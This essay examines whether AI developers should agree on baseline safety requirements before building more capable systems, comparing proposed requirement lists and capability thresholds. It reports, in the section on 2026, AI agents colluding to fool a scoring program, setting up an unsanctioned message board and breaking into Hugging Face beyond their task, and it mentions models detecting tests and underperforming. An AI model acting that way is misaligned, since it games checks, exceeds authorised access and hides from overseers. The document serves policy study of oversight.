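# Should AI developers agree on minimum safety requirements before building more capable systems?

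## The question and the argument behind it

The question is whether the people who build, study and govern advanced AI should agree on a baseline, meaning a short list of safety requirements that every developer must meet before building markedly more capable systems. A baseline would hold back only the developers who have not yet met it, unlike a pause, which halts everyone's work for a period. It is therefore a form of what the industry calls pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. By the end of 2026 two leading developers had put forward versions of the idea. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published a plan in September and principles for legislation in November, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November.

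### Models, tests and kinds of harm

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. "General-purpose" is a fairly loose term, which the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) applies to models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Many frontier models now work as agents, which means they use a computer over many steps to complete a task instead of answering one question.

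A developer starts by training a model, adjusting its internal numbers (the weights) first to predict text well and then to succeed at set tasks. Internal use begins when the company's own staff and software run the model, perhaps to write code or help build the next one. The company releases the model when it sells outsiders access or lets them download the weights. Some models are never released because the company wants them only for research. Whoever writes a baseline therefore has to choose a gate, which is a point before training, internal use or release that a developer may pass only if it meets the requirements.

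An evaluation tests what a model can do, or what it tends to do when it has a choice. A model may be able to break into a server but decline to, so results from one kind of test are weak evidence about the other. Bengio and colleagues found that testing before release had become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

Misuse is the use of a model for a harmful end, such as a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. Misalignment means that the model itself pursues something its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment can be trivial, as when a model cheats on a coding exercise. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct or stop a system, and it requires considerable capability as well as misalignment. A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse, theft or loss of control of a model less likely or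 less harmful.

### Who would be agreeing, and to what

The phrase "the AI safety field" covers researchers inside the companies, outside evaluators such as the research organisation METR, academics, and officials in bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. These groups do not form a single profession, and they can agree on different things. Academics and evaluators can agree on what the evidence shows. For example, more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries, contributed to the report by Bengio and colleagues, which makes no specific policy recommendations. Company researchers can agree on which methods work, but only executives can commit a company, and they cannot commit its rivals. Officials can compel companies to act, but only within their own countries.

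According to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), over 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter in the summer of 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to create tools for pacing AI development. The signatories agreed that they wanted such tools but lacked the authority to apply them.

The word "agree" can also refer to three kinds of instrument. One is a voluntary commitment, a promise that a company makes about its own conduct and can rewrite. For example, OpenAI (2025) reported that a committee of its board can delay a major release until the company resolves safety concerns, but the company gave the committee that power and could take it back. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which are documents in which a developer states its own thresholds,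 tests and safeguards. A threshold is the level of capability, computing power or some other measure at which requirements begin to apply.

A technical standard is a written specification of how to do something, or how to check that it has been done. A committee from many organisations usually writes it, and following it is voluntary unless a customer, an insurer or a statute requires it. A law is binding on everyone it covers and carries penalties.

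One form of agreement can develop into another, as when a legislature adopts a practice that companies began on their own. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that a few jurisdictions had started to do this. But public statements often don't specify which form of agreement they mean. OpenAI has recommended that frontier developers agree on "shared safety principles" and, in a later policy statement, asked for "shared standards" on when development should slow or stop. Either phrase could describe a joint promise, a specification or a statute, which differ considerably in who can break them and with what consequences.

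### Why the question became practical in 2026

Calls to slow AI go back at least to 2023. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that they made little sense then, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect. There was thus little in them to study, and nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. Two developments changed Amodei's mind. One, Amodei writes, is that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. This process, called recursive self-improvement, is a matter of degree, with human involvement shrinking as AI systems do more of the work. According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI models already write most of the code at major AI companies, while people still direct the work.

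The other development came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings.

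The agents were taking a test of hacking skill. Each received a piece of software with a known weakness and had to exploit it to retrieve a hidden code as proof of success. OpenAI intended every agent to work alone. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. In doing so, they found traces of one another and set up an unauthorised message board, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. They soon had a way to produce the codes without doing the tasks. Their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to reject these codes, so hundreds of them began working together to fool it.

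The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project, mostly as a search for clues about how the scorer worked. Around 700 agents took part, although their reasoning showed they recognised the attack as outside their task. Some others refused. The check they were trying to get around did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test, so the effort gained them nothing.

The damage was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, but that the events did not affect its customers' data. Amodei treats the incident as a grave warning but grants that it hurt no one and did minimal economic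 damage.

The attack matters for a baseline for two reasons. First, the model that drove it was for internal research only, so a requirement that applied at release would not have covered it. Second, OpenAI already had relevant safeguards but had not switched them on for these tests. The company estimates that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that agents attacked infrastructure over 100 times less often in the same test when they ran with the instructions and controls of the ordinary ChatGPT product. Both figures come from OpenAI, and the terms of METR's investigation excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

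Amodei's alarm depends on that last question. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast is based on a case that did little harm, so a reader may give it less weight. However, The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents acting against their developers' intentions, across all the major AI companies.

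### Six premises

Supporters of a baseline seldom write their argument out in full. Put together from what they do say, it runs as follows.

1. More capable systems could do grave harm if certain safeguards are missing.
2. People who disagree on much else can name those safeguards in a short list.
3. People can tell when a system reaches the line at which the list applies, and whether the safeguards work.
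4. Companies will not reliably wait alone, but they will wait if the same rule binds their rivals.
5. Companies and governments can lawfully make such an agreement and keep it.
6. The time gained is worth more than the delay costs.

The conclusion is that developers should agree on a baseline and build no markedly more capable systems until they meet it. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, groups the same issues into three broader categories, which are progress on safety, the ability to evaluate risk and the ability to restrain development. A society could be good at any one of these and still fail because it lacks another, and the argument likewise depends on all six of its premises.

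If more capable systems pose no grave danger (1), a baseline imposes a burden without any benefit. If the danger is real but nobody can write the list of requirements (2), developers can only agree to an indefinite halt. Without reliable measurement (3), a developer can claim that its new model falls below the threshold, or that its safeguards work, and nobody can show otherwise. An agreement also makes no difference if companies would wait without one or would race ahead despite one (4). If the agreement would be illegal or would collapse within months (5), the other premises describe something desirable but unachievable. And if delay does more harm than good (6), for instance because medical treatments arrive later, even a baseline that works perfectly leaves the world worse off.

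An argument that depends on six premises can easily be weaker than it seems. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give all six together only about a one in four chance. That estimate is too pessimistic in treating each premise as simply true or false, since a partly reliable test may be good enough. It is also too optimistic because it ignores tradeoffs between the premises. A shorter list of requirements is easier to agree on and follow, but it may leave out the safeguard that prevents the harm. A low threshold allows for measurement errors but delays many harmless systems.

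People who reject a premise do not always want less restraint. Amodei, OpenAI and the critics who think both are too timid agree on the danger itself (1). Those with most reason to doubt it see the July events as one company's security failure, a reading Amodei argues against. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) doubts that anybody can yet name the requirements (2), arguing that no one knows what pacing means or how to carry it out.

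Westover (2026) rejects the premise about measurement (3) in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Westover holds that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling one for a model capable enough to be dangerous, and argues that companies would then carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". Westover's colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, favour limiting the computing power that companies devote to AI research, which would not require anyone to judge whether a particular model is safe.

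No one fully denies that competition makes waiting hard (4), but Amodei thinks a single company can do more than the premise implies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top" in which one developer's good practices attract recruits and customers, which pushes other developers to copy them. OpenAI's conduct after the July incident also counts against a strict reading of the premise. The company paused part of its training and, in late August, was still holding back its largest planned run with no agreement in force. But it had just suffered a public failure, which gave it a stronger motive to wait than most companies have most of the time.

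The doubts about making and keeping an agreement (5) are more practical. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and pushback from President Trump as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that an agreement among American companies would not be enough even if it held, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and the US lead over China is far shorter.

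The sharpest disagreement is over the value of extra time (6). In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the forum writer wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause would break the momentum of investment and might mean that nobody ever builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), an outcome the writer considers worse than a moderate risk of extinction. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks a halt is very unlikely to last an extremely long time, and calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" compared with those of doing too little. Amodei and Leicht fall between the two, opposing a pause but favouring a slowdown. A baseline could amount to a pause or a slowdown, depending on how long developers take to meet it.

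## What could be on the list of requirements

The second premise is that people who disagree on much else can name the necessary safeguards in a short list. Several groups have already written such lists, some for companies to adopt and some for governments to impose, so we can compare their choices.

### What makes a list minimal

Each item on a minimal list closes some route to grave harm that the other items leave open. The list also leaves developers free to add further safeguards. Car makers already work this way. *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, an essay from about 2023 on the policy website OECD.AI, cites the car industry's standard for electronic systems, which sets stricter requirements for brakes than for warning lights because failed brakes do more damage.

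Best practice is what the most careful developers do at a given time. It changes as they learn, and a developer can fall short of it without being dangerous. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute offers to help developers work out practices that could later inform formal standards, and says that it does not seek to mandate anything. A practice can become a minimum requirement once people see that it is indispensable. But if the drafters include every good idea from the start, each developer will find something to object to.

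People also call such requirements "foundational", which can mean two different things. One is basic engineering that any careful developer would have, such as access controls, activity logs and sealed-off test environments. The other is scientific understanding, still limited, of how a model's goals form during training and carry over to new situations. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model may not learn a goal as intended even when the goal is specified correctly. A model that learns from human feedback can get its reward by doing what people want, or by taking over the mechanism that provides it.

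The July 2026 incident at OpenAI involved both an engineering lapse and a scientific question. A checklist could catch the lapse, which was leaving existing safeguards switched off, but it would take research to explain why hundreds of agents put so much effort into fooling a scoring program. Developers can agree to finish engineering work by a set date, but they can't promise to make a scientific discovery by then.

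### Process, result and understanding

Requirements also differ in what a developer must show. Under a process requirement, the developer must do something, such as run a test or write a report. For example, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI would like this documentation to amount to a full safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star".

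An inspector can easily check whether a developer followed a process, but this shows only that the work took place. A developer can complete every step while looking for the wrong dangers. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, adds that developers decide for themselves what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. They don't have to disclose these as decisions, so two companies could report the same process and have done very different things.

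A result requirement sets an outcome, such as a failure rate below a set level. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. Its failure rate is then probably below one per million miles, but only under the same conditions. If other drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars, the rate may be higher. Some users look for weaknesses in language models, which makes test results even less reliable. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

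Developers can also dispute which models a numerical threshold covers. The developer xAI set itself a threshold on MASK, a test of honesty. According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a newsletter article from Model Republic, xAI then released a coding model that scored 71.9%, which did not meet the threshold, and said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

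Under an understanding requirement, a developer would have to explain why a system behaves as it does, well enough to predict what it will do in untested cases. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas deeper theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Understanding can therefore support a guarantee that testing cannot. But understanding alone doesn't remove a danger, since a developer might know exactly why a model deceives people and still be unable to stop it. There is also no agreed way to check whether a developer understands its model well enough.

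### Five attempts at a list

The list with the widest backing emerged unplanned from companies' own safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies and identifies nine recurring elements. In the December edition, three of these appear in all twelve frameworks: measures against misuse of released models, some form of accountability, and a plan for updating the framework. Six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42) have all nine. In the March edition, only the plan for updating the framework appeared in every one.

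These counts cover only what companies wrote in their policies, and they leave out companies that published none. In December 2025, METR's index *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six companies, including Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China, that had promised a framework at a 2024 summit in Seoul but had not published one. Policies have also changed since the counts were made. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's policy originally committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026 the company substantially rewrote the policy, arguing that the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do.

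The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for binding AI rules, has published two lists of requirements for governments to impose. *FLI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy (SSP)* (2023) called for an immediate pause on all AI systems that did not meet its standards. *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) does not repeat that call. It sorts systems by how many of three traits they have to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence.

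A system with one trait would need a safety audit before release. A system with two would need a numerical limit on the risk of major harm, approved by national authorities. For a system with all three, the developer would have to prove mathematically that people can control it, including that it will never resist being turned off. The institute would also ban any training run that uses more than 10^27 arithmetic operations until countries agree to lift the cap. In early 2025 it judged that OpenAI's o3 model had two of the traits. It defines the third, strong autonomy, as carrying out many-step tasks without significant human oversight, and the agents of 2026 clearly do this. The 2025 list would therefore now require a mathematical proof for these systems, while OpenAI regards even an ordinary safety case for them as something to aim for.

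In the OECD.AI essay, a member of the European working group that drafts risk management standards for general-purpose AI names three properties that models should have before anyone develops more advanced ones. A model is interpretable if people can reasonably predict what it will do from its internal states alone. It is boundable if the developer can guarantee that it will fail no more than a certain share of the time, or only within predictable limits. It is corrigible if people can shut it down or change its objective at any point. The writer concedes that these criteria may seem unrealistic but says that an AI system passing the bar exam seemed equally unrealistic five years earlier. Europe has since taken a milder approach to thresholds. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, developers define their own measurable tiers of risk.

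*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a paper for that year's AI Safety Summit in the UK, proposes requiring affirmative evidence of safety. Before running a dangerous experiment, developers above a certain level of computing power would have to convince government inspectors that the risk is acceptable. The evidence might show how the system reaches its conclusions, that it cannot deceive people on its own initiative, or that bypassing its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. Miotti offers these only as examples and admits that experts do not know how to demonstrate safety this way. OpenAI's 2026 guidelines adopt part of the idea and would require a developer to produce evidence before training continues.

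Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) go furthest in describing what such evidence could be. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure. In one of their examples, an AI system screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires it to reject sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen, and the world model describes how molecular structures relate to disease. The verifier confirms that the risk from each accepted sequence stays below a set limit.

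The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that comes with a proof of safety is safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. For an error rate of one in a thousand and a plan of a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37%. Critics say that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them.

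The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this approach since 2024. Its programme was meant to build consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies what the AI does. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that Dalrymple, who directed the programme, cancelled a competition for teams to develop specialised AI because frontier models seemed likely to acquire the necessary skills anyway. The revised plan, which Ammann sets out in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), moves £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof and focuses first on cybersecurity. Ammann now considers timely international consensus on a gatekeeper less likely, so the approach has weaker prospects as a universal requirement.

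| Item | METR's common elements (December 2025) | Future of Life Institute (February 2025) | *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management* (about 2023) | Miotti (October 2023) | Dalrymple and colleagues (May 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When requirements apply | At capability thresholds (9 of 12 companies) | By number of traits, plus computing power | General-purpose models from GPT-4 onwards | Above a level of computing power | Above risk or capability thresholds |
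| Protecting weights from theft | 11 of 12 | Part of security plans and proofs for the most capable systems | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed separately |
| Testing | Drawing out full capability (7 of 12), at set times (9 of 12) | Audits with attempts to provoke failures | Monitoring for signs of coming accidents | Inspectors verify the developer's evidence | Useful but not sufficient |
| Limit on risk | No shared figure | Numerical limit, then formal proof | Guaranteed limit on failures | Below a level that regulators accept | Proof or numerical limit |
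| Understanding the model | Not listed | Not listed separately | Predictable from internal states | Suggested as evidence | Not needed if outputs can be verified |
| Shutting the system down | Not listed | Switch that nobody can remove | At any point | Government power to halt, with regular drills | Backup system recommended |
| Who decides | The company, with some oversight | National authorities | Expert committees and regulators | Government inspectors | Society sets the limits; anyone can check the proof |
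| If the developer falls short | Halt development (8 of 12) or release (9 of 12) | No approval | No more advanced models | No experiment | Not specified |

All five lists become stricter as systems become more dangerous, and all make some step depend on what the developer can show beforehand. This agreement is about the form of a baseline, and the lists have few specific items in common.

Their main disagreement is about the burden of proof. Company frameworks mostly rely on tests for dangerous capabilities, and work continues if the tests find none. Under the other four lists, the developer has to show that a system is safe. If the evidence is inconclusive, a company can continue under the first approach but has to stop under the second. Miotti also objected in 2023 that company policies did not require anyone to say what they would do after finding a danger. That objection is now partly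 out of date, since METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks two years later.

Numerical limits are also hard to agree on, even for people with similar views. Miotti recommended a global cap of 10^24 operations for training a model, and 16 months later the Future of Life Institute proposed a cap a thousand times higher. METR noted in March 2025 that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. If a baseline left that level open, each developer would set a different one.

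### Three candidates

A requirement is worth including only if it is necessary, outsiders can check it, and enough developers are willing to accept it.

There is a strong case that protecting model weights against theft is necessary, because a thief who has the weights can run the model without the filters and monitoring its developer uses to prevent misuse. But other people may soon get the same capabilities from open models. AISI found that two recent models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking skills of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Securing weights therefore gives defenders some extra months, unless developers of open models hold back too. It also doesn't stop a model from misbehaving while its own developer is running it, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

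Outside specialists can check how secure a model's weights are by trying to break in, provided that everyone agrees on what kind of attacker to imitate. Eleven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared cover weight security, but their standards differ widely. xAI aims to stop a motivated attacker without state backing, while G42's top level is meant to withstand concerted attempts with state support. Meta promises protection only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google DeepMind recommends a high level of security for models that could automate AI research, but adds that the whole field would have to adopt it, which is a reason to put weight security on a shared list. However, a developer whose business is publishing its weights could accept this requirement only until the day of release.

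The second candidate is a working channel for reporting incidents. It is less obviously necessary, because a report usually comes after the harm, but it can help others avoid repeating it. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted the agents' internet access and introduced real-time monitoring. AISI published the changes so that organisations doing similar work could learn from them.

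Inspectors can easily confirm that a reporting channel exists, but it is harder to find out whether people use it, since a year without reports may only mean that nobody reported the incidents that occurred. Inspectors could stage a mock incident and see whether a report arrives, much as Miotti suggests rehearsing an emergency shutdown. Incident reporting should be one of the easier requirements to accept, since OpenAI, Hugging Face and AISI have all disclosed incidents. The UK Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by members of parliament, lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the country's rules. Companies would probably still argue about how minor an incident has to be before they can keep it private, because a public report can lead to lawsuits.

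To demonstrate a solution to alignment, developers would have to show that a system pursues what people intend, including in situations it has never encountered. Whether this is necessary depends on how capable the system is. A weak model can be misaligned without doing much harm, and a somewhat stronger one may be safe under close supervision. For a system that could defeat its supervisors, it is hard to see what else would be enough.

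The greatest difficulty with this requirement is checking whether a system meets it. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that testing cannot easily rule out that a system recognises the test environment and behaves well only there. A formal proof could avoid this problem, but it needs a precise statement of what people want. The most ambitious level of specification in their paper covers everything that humans might want in every context, and nobody has written one. Developers who expect the necessary research to take decades would regard this requirement as a ban on more capable systems, and some supporters would include it for that reason.

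### Too weak or impossible

Anyone drafting a baseline from these candidates faces a dilemma. Companies most readily accept requirements they already meet, but those change little. The requirements that would resolve the danger depend on unsolved research problems, so imposing them would stop development for an unknown length of time. In its 2023 proposal, the Future of Life Institute says "let's not pause AI" and instead asks developers to stop training ever-larger models until they meet reasonable safety standards. If nobody can meet those standards, the proposal amounts to a pause for anyone at the frontier.

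The claim that acceptable requirements are too weak seems overstated, though, because developers don't always do what they know how to do, as OpenAI's lapse in July showed. A requirement to monitor internal tests would have called for no new science and might have prevented the attack. Companies also broadly know what strong security against theft involves, but they differ in how much they are prepared to spend on it. A list of such requirements would be short and mostly checkable, and it would change what some developers do. It would not be enough for a system that can evade monitoring.

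A baseline can reserve the requirements that no one can meet yet for systems dangerous enough to need them. The Future of Life Institute's tiers and the companies' thresholds both work this way. This makes an agreement easier to sign, because developers don't have to meet those requirements now. But if the science is still inadequate when they reach the higher level, they will have to stop, and the pressure to drop the requirements is likely to be greatest then.

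Supporters of a thin list reply that developers can extend it step by step. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed this in a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). Developers would agree on a first limit and a concrete milestone to reach before anyone exceeds it, then do the same for later limits. OpenAI wants the first requirement to concern monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise recommend using cheaper tests now while researchers develop stronger guarantees.

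There is some evidence that lists of requirements grow. Twelve companies had adopted 84 of a possible 108 elements (METR's nine for each company) in March 2025 and 89 in December. Two of the five additions were conditions for halting development or release. But the number of frameworks with capability thresholds stayed at nine, and the number that commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities stayed at seven. Both elements matter a great deal because a developer that underestimates its model may never apply the stricter requirements.

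The counterargument is that developers tend to do no more than a minimum standard requires. Once a list exists, any safeguard beyond it costs a developer money that its rivals need not spend, and customers and officials may treat compliance as proof of safety. Model Republic reports that xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49% on the honesty test, just inside the company's threshold. That result would be expected if xAI were aiming for the limit, but a single score cannot show that it was. Google DeepMind's remark that the whole field must adopt its stricter security level also suggests that companies hesitate to go much further than their competitors.

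This objection is weaker where developers would otherwise do even less, because a minimum that becomes a ceiling is still better than no minimum. It is stronger against the hope that a weak list will improve on its own. Lists can also shrink, sometimes for good reasons. The NIH Guidelines on recombinant DNA, the American rules for gene-splicing research, became looser as evidence of safety accumulated. Developers who sign a weak list expecting to strengthen it would therefore do well to agree at the outset what evidence would trigger the next requirement, before any of them has a model that the decision could delay.

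## How to tell that a system is more capable

Applying a tiered list of requirements means ranking systems by capability, which the third premise assumes people can do. A suitable measure has to be available before the danger arises, and the same score has to mean the same thing at every company. Laws mostly use computing power, while companies' own frameworks mostly use tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI has proposed adding perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better).

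### Computing power

A developer knows roughly how much computing power a model will need before training starts. For pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that make up the training text. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when the training program works out how to correct the error. That gives the factor of 6.

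Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The training would take an estimated 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25, operations. This is just above 10^25, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and about an eighth of 10^26, the level that California and New York use to define a frontier model. To cross the American threshold, the same model would need more than 80 trillion training tokens. Outsiders can check such figures fairly well, because a run of this size occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks.

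The main weakness of a fixed threshold is that the same number of operations produces a more capable system every year. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured this by combining model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data cut the computation needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44. At that rate, the computation needed halves about every 13 months, and a fixed threshold becomes ten times too loose in less than four years.

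The rate at the frontier may well differ. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations per run, a millionth of the EU threshold, and they suggest that careful selection of data matters less for large models. They also think the main benefit of better designs was to make very large runs possible, a benefit their small runs could not measure.

Computation after pretraining causes a separate problem, because a developer can improve a finished text predictor through reinforcement learning and by letting it write out long reasoning before it answers. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that most planned laws assumed that larger pretraining runs were the path to more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to reasoning. The research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single capability index, found that growth in the best score sped up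 by 90% in April 2024, at about the time reasoning models appeared. In a separate analysis, it found that reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast as other models.

Lawmakers can fix part of this problem by counting reinforcement learning towards the total, as California does. But neither the Californian nor the European figure includes the computation a finished model uses while working on a task. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents achieved what they did partly because hundreds of them worked together, and running more copies of a model adds nothing to its training total. Computing power therefore works best as a first filter to identify the few developers whose models deserve a closer look, but it is a poor guide to what any of those models can do.

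### Tested abilities

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, regardless of what it took to build. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It has a "high" level for models that could make existing routes to such harm easier, and a "critical" level for models that could create new ones.

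In biology, a model reaches the high level if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, and the critical level if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the high level if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and the critical level if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. In AI research, a model reaches the high level if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant.

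OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives two signs that a model has reached the critical level in AI research. One is that a jump in capability like the one from o1 to o3 takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that this pace lasts for several months. A developer could confirm this only after months of the acceleration the threshold is meant to catch. The other sign, which would come earlier, is an agent that outperforms human research scientists. Anthropic's 2025 policy used a different marker, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. A model could reach one company's threshold and not the other's, so shared minimum requirements would need a common definition.

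Developers cannot observe most of these abilities directly. It would be too dangerous, for example, to ask novices to make a pathogen, so developers use substitutes such as exam questions, laboratory planning exercises and simulated computer networks. A model may do poorly on these because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it clumsy instructions, too few tools or too little time. A customer may later find a better method. The model may also have refused a task it could have done, or detected the test and performed below its ability.

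Even a careful test has a wide margin of error. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A rule meant for models with a 40-hour horizon might then take effect at a true horizon anywhere between about 17 and 92 hours. If horizons double every four months, an error of that size equals about five months of progress.

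Measures of this kind are therefore better at showing how fast models are improving than when a model has crossed a capability threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A task that challenges the best models can take a skilled person days or weeks, so measuring its difficulty is expensive.

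### Perplexity

A language model predicts text one token at a time, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability that it gave to the token that actually followed. The loss is close to zero when the model confidently expected the right token and large when it did not. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln(p))

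Suppose a model gave the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, and exp(1.39) is 4. On average, the model did as well as if it had chosen evenly among four possible tokens each time. Log-perplexity, the figure that OpenAI publishes, is the average loss, here 1.39.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) makes the case for measuring capability by loss. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that later techniques mostly harness it. If so, a single number reflects progress in many abilities at once, including some that nobody has thought to test. A developer can also watch the loss fall during a training run and stop at an agreed figure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented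 Anthropic's own loss curve in reply. Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

Models' prediction scores are comparable only when the models are tested on the same text. Computer code, for example, contains many fixed patterns that make it easier to predict than conversation. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measures models separately on 546 domains of English text and code, because a good average can hide a poor fit to some of them. OpenAI measured its models on a small set of its own unpublished code, so rivals cannot test their models on it. If developers agreed on a common limit, they would need to use the same test text, and somebody would have to keep it out of every company's training data.

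The scores also depend on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16. Its perplexity on that word is 16. Another model splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4. The probability of the whole word is still 1/16, so the second model predicted it equally well, but its perplexity per token is 4. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would seem closer to any fixed limit than they are. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to correct. One way is to divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, which gives both models in the example the same score.

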